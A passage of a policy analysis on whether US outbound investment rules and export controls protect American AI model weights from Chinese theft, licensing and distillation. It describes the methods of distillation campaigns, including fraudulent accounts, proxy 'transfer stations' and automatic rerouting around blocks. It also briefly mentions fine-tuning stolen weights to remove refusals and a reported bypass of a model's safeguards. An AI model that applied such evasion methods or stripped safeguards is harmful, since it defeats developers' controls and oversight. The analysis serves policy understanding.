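China's own policies did much to drive investors away. Wang describes how regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 and then acted against other internet companies. They investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had to give up its New York listing. Chinese companies also risked removal from US exchanges under an American law, because of a dispute over audits. Venture funds make money by selling their stakes, usually when a company lists or another company buys it, so these events made Chinese start-ups less attractive regardless of the outbound rule. By 2025 the median wait for such a sale in Chinese AI was more than nine years, up from five or six in the late 2010s.

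American measures other than the outbound rule also had some effect. Export controls on chips made it less certain that a Chinese developer could train competitive models. Chinese lawyers writing in 2025 reported longer and more expensive CFIUS reviews for deals with Chinese parties. In *Venture Capital 2025*, Chen and Gao (2025) found that American funds had made large cuts in venture investment and that institutions were moving their money to South-East Asia and India.

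China's own investment rules, in force since 1 June 2026, let authorities review overseas investments and technology transfers on national security grounds, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). They also cover services, such as sending technical experts abroad or training people there. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said the rules mainly target Chinese companies and investors, to stop sensitive technology from leaving China without Beijing's approval.

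The Chinese rules do not restrict American investment in China, and observers expect Beijing to keep welcoming foreign investors. The rules could still discourage Americans by making it harder to sell their stakes. Beijing has already blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, so an American fund that backs a Chinese AI company now has to consider that Beijing might forbid a sale to an American buyer, even where the US rule allowed the original investment. From mid-2026, a fall in American investment could be due to either government.

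China's commerce ministry said the US proposal to expand its outbound investment restrictions was discriminatory and reserved the right to take countermeasures, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). The complaint is weak evidence that Beijing expects to lose much capital, because the proposal also covers biotechnology and other fields, and governments often object to restrictions on principle.

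### Whether the rule bites or came too late

The strongest argument for the rule's importance is that it reduced US investment before it took effect. Wang writes that the August 2023 executive order accelerated the retreat of foreign capital, as international firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left in anticipation. If so, comparing 2024 with 2025 misses most of the effect. But Sequoia announced its separation in June 2023, two months before the order, and GGV followed in September. Washington had been discussing limits for years, and both firms also had commercial reasons to leave, so it is uncertain how much the order contributed.

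Supporters also value the programme as a warning to investors. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the Associated Press that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets" that Washington is tracking American capital and what it helps to build. A fund that heeds that warning may avoid even legal deals. The rule would then keep out more US money than its text requires, but counting notifications would not reveal this effect.

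Wang still doubts that the rule will change much. She argues that it may slow Chinese AI slightly, but that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint", and that governments that want to limit Chinese developers should look at their access to foreign customers instead. She accepts that the rule cuts off the help that comes with American money. Evidence from 2026 supports her view of the largest developers, which have raised enormous sums at home.

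Investors from other countries could also take the place of Americans. Ngor Luong, who co-wrote the CSET study, urged Washington to talk to its allies about such "backfilling" by their investors, according to Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*. The COINS Act directs the government to encourage similar rules abroad. Allied cooperation would make little difference to DeepSeek's funding round, because Chinese investors alone could fill it.

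The rule is more likely to matter to young companies. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, while investors concentrated more money in a few large rounds. American venture funds used to back start-ups at this early stage, which cannot list in Hong Kong or draw on a profitable parent company. Many of them fall outside the current rule but would come under the proposed ban.

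## Whether the rule blocks any route to US weights

A Chinese developer could obtain an American model's weights by stealing them, by buying the company that owns them, or by getting them from a willing partner. It could also copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, or download the weights if the American developer has published them. Of these routes, the outbound investment rule directly covers only certain partnerships.

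*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, contains the best-known list of ways to steal weights. It describes 38 methods in nine groups, including exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and physically breaking in. None of them requires an American to own part of a Chinese company. The list covers only theft, so it leaves out transfers that a developer agrees to, the kind an investment rule is most likely to affect.

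| Route | What the outbound rule changes | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Nothing directly | The developer's own security |
| Insiders | Nothing, because the rule does not cover employment | Limits on staff access, trade secret law |
| Suppliers and cloud hosts | Nothing, unless they set up AI development in China | Contracts, encryption, monitoring |
| Purchase of an American developer | Nothing, if the buyer pays cash | CFIUS |
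| Joint venture or subsidiary in China that develops AI | Prohibits some and requires reports on others | The outbound rule |
| Licence of the weights for a fee | Nothing | The developer's unwillingness to sell |
| Distillation through paid access | Nothing | Account checks, detection, blocking |
| Open release | Nothing | None after publication |

### Break-ins and insiders

A developer has to keep its weights on many servers to answer customers' questions, and an intruder who gains control of one server may be able to copy them. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that no developer could yet withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Attackers have since gained new tools, including AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including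 large technology companies, and had got into a few of them.

Developers have also improved their defences. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because weight files are much larger than the answers a model sends to customers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. At one megabyte a second, an intruder would need about 23 days to copy it, which gives the developer time to notice.

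The outbound rule doesn't make it harder to break in and steal model weights, and an intelligence service doesn't need American investment to do so. The rule's closest connection to such theft is that it requires Americans to report investments in Chinese companies that build hacking tools. The proposed rule would ban those investments.

An insider may be able to steal weights without breaking in. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. The charges concerned know-how rather than weights, but someone with the right access could copy weights in much the same way.

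While still working for Google, Ding travelled to China to raise money for his start-up. If the outbound rule had existed then, it might have kept an American fund from backing the start-up, but Chinese investors could have supplied the money. The rule would not have kept him from copying the files. Developers can guard against insiders themselves by giving few people access to the weights, requiring two people to approve a copy, and logging what people with access do. Criminal law helps after a theft if the insider is still within reach of an American court.

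### Suppliers, cloud hosts and customers

Developers often share their weights with companies they trust, and a security lapse at one of those companies can expose the weights even if the developer's own systems are sound. Large American models run in data centres belonging to cloud companies, and some customers receive a copy to run on their own machines. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online without the developer's permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

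An American cloud company that keeps a closed model in Virginia has made no investment in China, so the rule does not apply. If the company copies the model to a new data centre in Shanghai, the rule covers that operation only if it leads to covered work. For AI, that means developing a system, according to the text of the rule that WilmerHale reproduces. Running a finished model for customers is probably not development, so a data centre that does only that seems to fall outside the rule, even though it puts a complete copy of the weights in China.

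In January 2025 the Commerce Department also warned American cloud providers about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights, as Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains. If the parent company were Chinese, it would obtain its own model, trained on American machines, rather than an American developer's model. As with other cloud services, the outbound rule does not cover this.

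### Buying an American developer

A Chinese purchase of an American developer, weights included, is a matter for CFIUS, and the outbound rule normally has no bearing on it.

The one unusual exception is a purchase in which a private Chinese AI developer pays with its own shares. The American sellers would then acquire a stake in a covered foreign person, so the outbound rule could prohibit the exchange or require a report, even if CFIUS had no objection. Paying in cash would avoid the problem, as would paying in listed shares if the exception for publicly traded securities applied.

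A failing developer might instead sell only its weights. CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses, and weights alone may not count as one, particularly if the seller keeps its staff, customers and name. The outbound rule covers American investment, and the buyer would receive none. Export controls would be the main federal limit on such a sale.

### Joint ventures and subsidiaries in China

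The outbound rule applies when an American developer joins a Chinese partner to build covered AI, or opens its own subsidiary in China to do so. It applies even if the American contributes no cash, because the covered act is entering the venture or developing the operations. An American reporting a deal must describe any "other assets" that changed hands as well as any money, and those assets could include weights.

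The Chinese partner does not need to be an AI company, because the rule treats any Chinese participant in a covered joint venture as a covered foreign person. Whether the deal is prohibited or notifiable depends on what the venture itself will do. A venture with a Chinese carmaker that trains a model using more than 10^25 operations is therefore prohibited, even if the carmaker has never developed AI software.

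A chip venture shows that an American company might contribute technology in this way. In 2016 the American chipmaker AMD formed joint ventures with a Chinese investment company, Tianjin Haiguang, and agreed to license them processor technology for $293 million plus royalties. The ventures produced server chips based on AMD's designs. In June 2019 the Commerce Department added the partner and the ventures to the Entity List, but by then they already had the designs. Model weights contributed to a venture would be at least as hard to recover.

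Weights in China are also more exposed to theft and official pressure, even when an American company owns the servers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Local staff would maintain the machines, and in a joint venture some of them would work for the partner. The rule contributes most directly to weight security by preventing American developers from opening new AI laboratories in China, which leaves fewer places where Chinese authorities could demand a copy of the weights or an employee could make one.

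That contribution has several limits. For some ventures, the rule only requires a report. Suppose an American company contributes an older model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and the venture has no military or other prohibited purpose. The company must notify Treasury of the deal, but Treasury may not learn about the transfer until the Chinese partner's engineers have had the weights for a month.

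The leading American developers also show little sign of wanting such ventures. OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. Both companies lost customers as a result, and neither would have much reason to hand over weights after refusing to sell access. American companies that need AI for Chinese customers can use Chinese models. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China.

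American companies have also been cutting back research in China. IBM closed its main research and development operation there in 2024, and Amazon closed an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025. Cost, export controls and political tension probably mattered more to these decisions than a rule about new investments. The ban might still matter if a developer ran short of money, or if Beijing offered access to the Chinese market in return for a local partnership.

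### One model under different arrangements

Suppose an American developer has a closed model with 100 billion active weights, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A private Chinese phone maker wants a version for its customers and offers the developer $200 million for a copy of the weights.

The two companies might form a joint venture to fine-tune the model and sell access to the result. This fine-tuning probably counts as developing an AI system, because the rule exempts adapted models only for internal, non-commercial use.

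The next step is to count the training. If the venture fine-tunes the model on 10 billion word fragments, it adds:

6 × (10^11) × (10^10) = 6 × 10^21 operations

Training the finished system has taken just over 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the prohibition threshold. If all the training counts, which is the more natural reading of the text, the American may not enter the venture. If only the added training counts, the venture is below even the reporting threshold, and the rule applies only if the system is for one of the listed uses. The proposed flat ban would prohibit the venture on either reading.

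The developer might instead open a wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai to fine-tune the model and sell the service. The same calculation applies, so opening the subsidiary is prohibited if the original training counts. The exception for transactions within a corporate group doesn't help, because it protects covered work only if the subsidiary was already doing it before 2 January 2025.

Some American companies have older laboratories in China, such as the one Microsoft has run in Beijing since 1998. If such a laboratory was adapting large models for sale in 2024, its parent may keep paying for that work. It is less clear whether the parent could send it a much more powerful model in 2026. The exception covers a transaction that "maintains" earlier covered activities, so a company could argue that adapting a new model is the same activity as adapting an old one. Copying the model to an existing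 subsidiary may not even be a covered transaction, because the parent acquires nothing.

The simplest arrangement is a licence. The phone maker pays $200 million for a copy of the weights and fine-tunes them itself. The outbound rule does not apply, because the American developer receives no shares, board seat or other investor's rights. It would apply if the phone maker paid in its own private shares and its AI work was covered by the rule. It might also apply if the developer's fee included a share of the phone maker's profits, since the rule includes interests "equivalent" to equity.

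| Arrangement | Who controls the copy in China | Result under the rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint venture that adapts the model | Both companies | Prohibited, if the original training counts |
| New subsidiary that adapts the model | The American parent | Prohibited, if the original training counts |
| Subsidiary doing this work since before 2 January 2025 | The American parent | Allowed, if it maintains the earlier work |
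| New subsidiary that runs the model unchanged | The American parent | Probably outside the rule |
| Licence for a cash fee | The Chinese company | Outside the rule |

These results are almost backwards for weight security. The rule can ban a subsidiary, where the American developer keeps the most control over a copy of the weights, but it does not restrict licensing, where the developer keeps the least. This makes sense because the rule covers investment and leaves the transfer of technology to export controls.

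### Distillation through paid access

Unlike the theft of a leading model's weights, distillation has left a good deal of public evidence.

According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's paid interface in 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

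In February 2026 Anthropic published more precise figures, saying that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts instead of a single very large customer. In the same month Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning.

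These are the developers' own counts, and only they can see their customer records. The developers also have a commercial interest in presenting Chinese competitors as copyists. The US government has since made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

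The agencies described several ways of getting access. Some requests went directly to the developers' own services, and others went through cloud companies or resellers that hide who the customer is. Chinese companies also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one path, software automatically switched the requests to another.

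The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a claim that is harder to accept if judged only by the volume of data. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But volume may understate the value of distilled data, because developers tend to use a stronger model's answers late in training, when a small amount of good data can improve a model a great deal. Distillation probably saved the companies time and money, but they still had to train capable models first.

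China has denied the accusations and defended the practice. When the White House made similar claims in April 2026, the Chinese Embassy called them baseless, according to Particle News' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy US AI Models*. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but they object that the companies broke the developers' terms and disguised their identities to use it on models they had no permission to copy.

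The outbound rule does not stop any of this, because the Chinese developer is buying a service from an American company. It gives up no shares, so there is no American investment to prohibit. The flat ban in the proposed rule would not stop it either. At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers cost $15,000, which a small company could pay without any outside investor.

The current rule would even allow an American to invest in a Chinese proxy service that only forwards requests and does not modify the models. The proposed rule might change that if Treasury counted the service's own software as an SI system.

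Export controls are not an obvious remedy either. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), Commerce has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the user cannot download the software and receives no code. Chatbot users have this kind of access.

The government has so far responded mainly by cooperating with developers. In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence with them and help them build joint defences. Uren doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Developers can verify customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and conceal a model's detailed reasoning, but each measure also inconveniences honest customers.

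### Open release

When an American developer publishes its weights, anyone in China can download them. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The outbound rule does not cover publication. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

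The rule depends little on whether the weights involved are secret. It could prohibit a joint venture in China that adapts an openly released American model, even though the Chinese partner could already download the same weights.

### The export control on closed weights

Export controls could cover the licences that the outbound rule does not, and for a short time they were supposed to. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights.

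The control, classified as 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would need a licence, which Commerce would normally refuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control also covered some weights that companies produced abroad.

The control excluded open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones. Guarding those closed models would have achieved little, because anyone could download a better one.

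If Commerce had enforced the control, the American developer in the example above would have needed an export licence to send its model's weights to the phone maker, to a joint venture or to its own subsidiary in Shanghai. The control would not have physically prevented theft, and it did not cover distillation.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but the compliance date for most of its provisions was 15 May, according to GAO, the investigative office of Congress. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told enforcement staff not to apply it.

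The press release did not repeal the regulation, however, and the control on weights remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the control. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule, which would have made it subject to a law that lets Congress review new regulations.

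The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives the Federal Register citation. The new rule mainly restricts chips and remote computing. It keeps a few parts of the old rule, but not 4E091, the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that Commerce removed this classification.

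### What control on weights remains

Since the repeal, the Commerce Department's control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. Sending weights abroad is probably still an export, because whoever receives them receives the technology itself. But most exports do not need a licence. A closed model with no specific classification would probably fall into the catch-all category for ordinary commercial technology, which American companies can usually send to China without a licence.

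An American developer would need a licence to send weights to a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, or to a Chinese military intelligence body, regardless of how Commerce classifies the weights. In the example, the need for a licence would depend on whether Commerce had listed the phone maker and on what the developer knew about the company's plans for the model.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did so on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality,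 so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter covered much more than a transfer of weights, because Commerce treated ordinary use of the models as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this interpretation doubtful. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it releases the technology, and a person who types a question into Claude never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users reconstruct part of the model from its answers. But with effort, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations do not treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code.

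Commerce relaxed the requirement for a list of trusted organisations in late June and lifted it on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The legal objections to restricting chatbot access are weaker when a developer hands over the weights, so Commerce could probably use another letter to stop a licence or a joint venture. But Commerce would have to know about the deal beforehand, and a developer licensing unlisted weights to an unlisted company might have no duty to tell anyone.

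The repeal may also have narrowed CFIUS's powers. CFIUS can review some minority investments in American companies that make "critical technologies" if the foreign investor gets a board seat or access to technical information. Whether a technology is critical depends largely on export-control lists. With 4E091 gone, owning the weights of a very large closed model is no longer enough to bring a developer under this review, though the developer may qualify for other reasons, such as the personal data it holds. CFIUS can still review a purchase that would give a Chinese company control.

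## Whether less money for Chinese developers makes US weights safer

Limits on American investment could still protect American weights indirectly, by making Chinese developers less able to steal a model or use a stolen one. But they could also put the weights at greater risk, if a developer that loses lawful help becomes more willing to steal.

### The expected loss from theft

A simple formula separates these effects:

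expected loss = A × S × V

A is the chance that someone tries to steal a model's weights in a given year, S is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and V is the value of the weights to the thief. If A is 40 per cent, S is 25 per cent and V is $1 billion, the expected loss (A × S × V) is $100 million a year. These numbers are invented, since nobody outside the intelligence services could estimate the real ones with any confidence. V is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a thief who uses a model for cyberattacks may do far more damage than the model is worth to him.

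The defender's part of the formula is in S and depends on how many people can reach the weights, how fast data can leave the servers and how soon someone notices. Cutting Chinese developers' funding changes none of this, so it could reduce the expected loss only by changing the attacker's motive, the attacker's means or how the weights are used afterwards.

Means are the least promising of the three. A break-in or a bribe costs far less than training a leading model, so only a developer very short of money would be unable to afford an attempt. But a poorer developer might hire less skilled intruders, which would lower S a little.

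The remaining factors are use and motive, which may work against each other. The outbound rule probably costs Chinese AI companies between 0.2 and 5 per cent of their funding, after other investors have replaced some of the American money. If V falls in the same proportion, the expected loss in the example drops from $100 million to between $99.8 million and $95 million. But if V falls by a fraction d, a proportional rise in A of d ÷ (1 − d) would cancel the gain. For a 5 per cent fall in V, A would have to rise by 5.3 per cent, which would take the chance of an attempt from 40 per cent to about 42 per cent.

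### What it costs to use stolen weights

The argument that less money for Chinese developers protects US weights is that a poorer developer can do less with a stolen model. Whether that is true depends on what the developer wants to do with it.

A model with a trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active for each token, fills one terabyte when stored at one byte per weight. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes of fast memory, so the model barely fits on one server and runs better on two. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, one server costs about $210,000 a year and two cost about $420,000.

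Serving the public takes much more. Suppose ten million people each use 20,000 tokens a day. At two operations per active weight for each token, the daily total is:

(10^7) × (2 × 10^4) × 2 × (10^11) = 4 × 10^22 operations

An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but it may reach only a tenth of that when generating text, because much of its time goes to fetching weights from memory. At that rate the service needs about 4,600 chips running day and night, and more at busy hours.

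The computing needed for further training depends on the amount of data. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes here, which requires at least 15 servers. Training on ten billion tokens, enough to change how the model behaves and probably to remove its refusals, would take those servers about two days if the chips ran at 30 per cent of their top speed. Training on ten trillion tokens takes a thousand times as much computing.

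| Use of the stolen model | Chips | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| Running a private copy | 8 to 16 | $0.2 million to $0.4 million a year |
| Further training on 10 billion tokens | 120 for two days | $17,000 |
| Further training on 10 trillion tokens | 10,000 for 23 days | $17 million |
| Serving ten million users | 4,600 | $120 million a year |

A start-up with $5 million could not run the popular service or the long training run, so a lack of money does make the weights worth less to such a company. DeepSeek could run the service for a year on about 0.5 per cent of what it raised in 2026.

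The uses of a stolen model that need little money also need no public launch. A small team could search a private copy for security flaws, or study it to find tricks that would work against the American developer's own customers. It could also use the copy for distillation, without the account checks that a paying customer faces. Two servers could produce ten billion tokens of answers in about two weeks. A company that sold the stolen model openly would run a greater risk, because the American developer might recognise its own model from the answers. Capital limits therefore do most to discourage open sale, which a thief already has good reason to avoid.

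A thief also needs software that can run the model across several chips, and may have to write it if the model's design is unusual. A poorer company might struggle to hire the engineers to do this. But the leading Chinese developers already run their own trillion-weight models and could adapt their existing software.

### Whether money or chips is the tighter limit

A developer needs chips to do anything large-scale with a stolen model. If it cannot get them, losing some of its funding makes little difference.

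The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy them even for a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement. A Chinese developer could get around these restrictions by renting chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia.

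A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The rule, which limits Chinese developers' computing power, came less than a month after Treasury proposed the wider limit on their capital.

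The rule works by controlling chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers later transfers, so it can apply to a data centre that starts with other customers and then takes on Chinese ones. Data centres that were already providing that much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned operators.

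"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. Commerce calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Renting 760 chips for a year at $3 an hour each costs about $20 million. A Chinese company with a smaller computing budget runs out of money before it reaches the threshold, while one with a larger budget runs into the licence requirement first. DeepSeek's two funding rounds, worth about $23 billion together, would pay for roughly 875,000 such chips for a year, so the supply of chips limits DeepSeek much more than money does.

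Small start-ups are below the $20 million line. They are the companies most likely to feel the loss of American investors, but they are less likely to be able to steal a leading model's weights. The developers with the most technical skill, and probably the closest contact with the state, are far above the line.

The $20 million figure is only a rough guide. A developer may rent from several unlinked data centres, or share one centre's allowance with other Chinese customers. It can also buy Chinese-made chips, and some American chips reach China illegally. Even the allowance is substantial. In a year, 760 chips running at 30 per cent of their top speed perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than the estimate for training GLM-5.

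The US government can also loosen the limit. In January 2026, through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Commerce moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own remote customers. The more chips Commerce licenses, the more a developer's budget matters, so loosening chip controls would make the outbound investment rule more important.

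Neither limit does much to prevent the use of a private copy of a stolen model. Eight to sixteen chips are 1 to 2 per cent of the threshold in the remote access rule, and Chinese companies already own many times that number.

### How the capability gap changes the value

Stolen weights are worth more to a developer whose own models are far behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to compare the best downloadable models with the best closed ones on public sale. On 3 December 2026 the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the field that matters most for theft, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

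Both estimates probably understate what a thief could gain. They compare models that customers can already use, but American developers keep stronger models in their laboratories, and an intruder would presumably look for those. Distilled models can also do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work. However, a Chinese developer may have an unpublished model that is better than its published one.

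The gap gives a rough idea of how long a theft pays off. If the thief needs a month to get the model working, then:

months of advantage = gap − 1

A three-month gap gives the thief two months of advantage, and a gap of six and a half months gives it five and a half months. After that, the thief's own models have caught up with the stolen one, though the thief has still saved the training cost.

This is a problem for the case for protection, because the outbound rule is meant to slow Chinese developers down. Suppose the rule cuts their funding by 5 per cent and their progress slows by the same proportion. Over a year they lose 0.6 months, so a three-month gap becomes 3.6 months. The advantage from a theft rises from 2 months to 2.6, an increase of 30 per cent. Even if the thief can make 5 per cent less use of the stolen weights, their value to the thief rises by nearly a quarter. For the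 cybersecurity gap, that value rises by about 5 per cent.

Progress is unlikely to slow that much, particularly at developers that are short of chips rather than money. If it slows by only a third as much, the value of the weights rises by about 4.5 per cent with the three-month gap and falls by about 1.5 per cent with the cybersecurity gap. So the effect is small, and it could raise or lower the value of the weights.

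Chip controls raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they hold Chinese developers back more. American officials may well accept this, since both policies are meant to keep China behind. But US model weights need stronger protection the more these policies succeed.

### Whether restriction encourages theft

Besides the capability gap, cost might lead a restricted developer to steal. A developer that wants a better model can build one or copy someone else's, and anything that makes building harder makes copying more attractive. Losing access to American money, and to the introductions and advice that come with it, makes it harder for a Chinese company to build one lawfully.

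The timing does not fit this explanation well. American agencies date the large distillation campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, before the outbound rule took effect. The 2023 executive order had already made investors cautious, but several of the accused companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had little American venture money to lose.

A shortage of chips is a more convincing motive for copying, because distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less training compute. American developers' refusal to sell to Chinese customers may also matter, since a company that cannot lawfully open an account has to disguise itself to get one. If restrictions encourage copying, limits on chips and accounts probably contribute much more than the outbound rule.

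State-backed theft depends even less on venture funding. An intelligence service has its own budget and reasons for wanting a model, and it can pass the weights to whichever company it likes. For such an attacker, the outbound rule changes neither A nor S. It might change V slightly if the receiving company were short of money, but the state could fund the company too.

A separate objection is that the US government learns less about Chinese companies when Americans stop investing in them. An investor may visit the offices, meet the engineers and ask where the technology came from. Treasury receives reports on notifiable deals, which partly addresses this objection.

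Those reports are less useful for detecting theft, because investors can report only what they know, and a founder who had stolen a model would be unlikely to tell them. The proposed flat ban would end routine reporting on AI investments anyway.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is a useful test of whether a shortage of capital can discourage theft. He was trying to start a company and needed investors, so a shortage ought to discourage people in his position.

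Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains large models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted the contents into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files this way.

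These files held know-how about building data centres for training, not model weights, but a thief with stolen weights might want that know-how too.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, sent Ding emails about a job as its chief technology officer. The pay was about $14,800 a month, or roughly $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and shares. That salary is modest even for a start-up, which supports the view that capital limits would seldom leave a company unable to afford an insider. Ding later joined meetings in China to raise money for Rongshu.

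By May 2023 he had founded a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds and trains start-ups. In November he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital, and pitched the company at an investor conference. A Zhisuan document from that week mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

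In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence included his statements to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He had also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

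In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the guilty verdicts on all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

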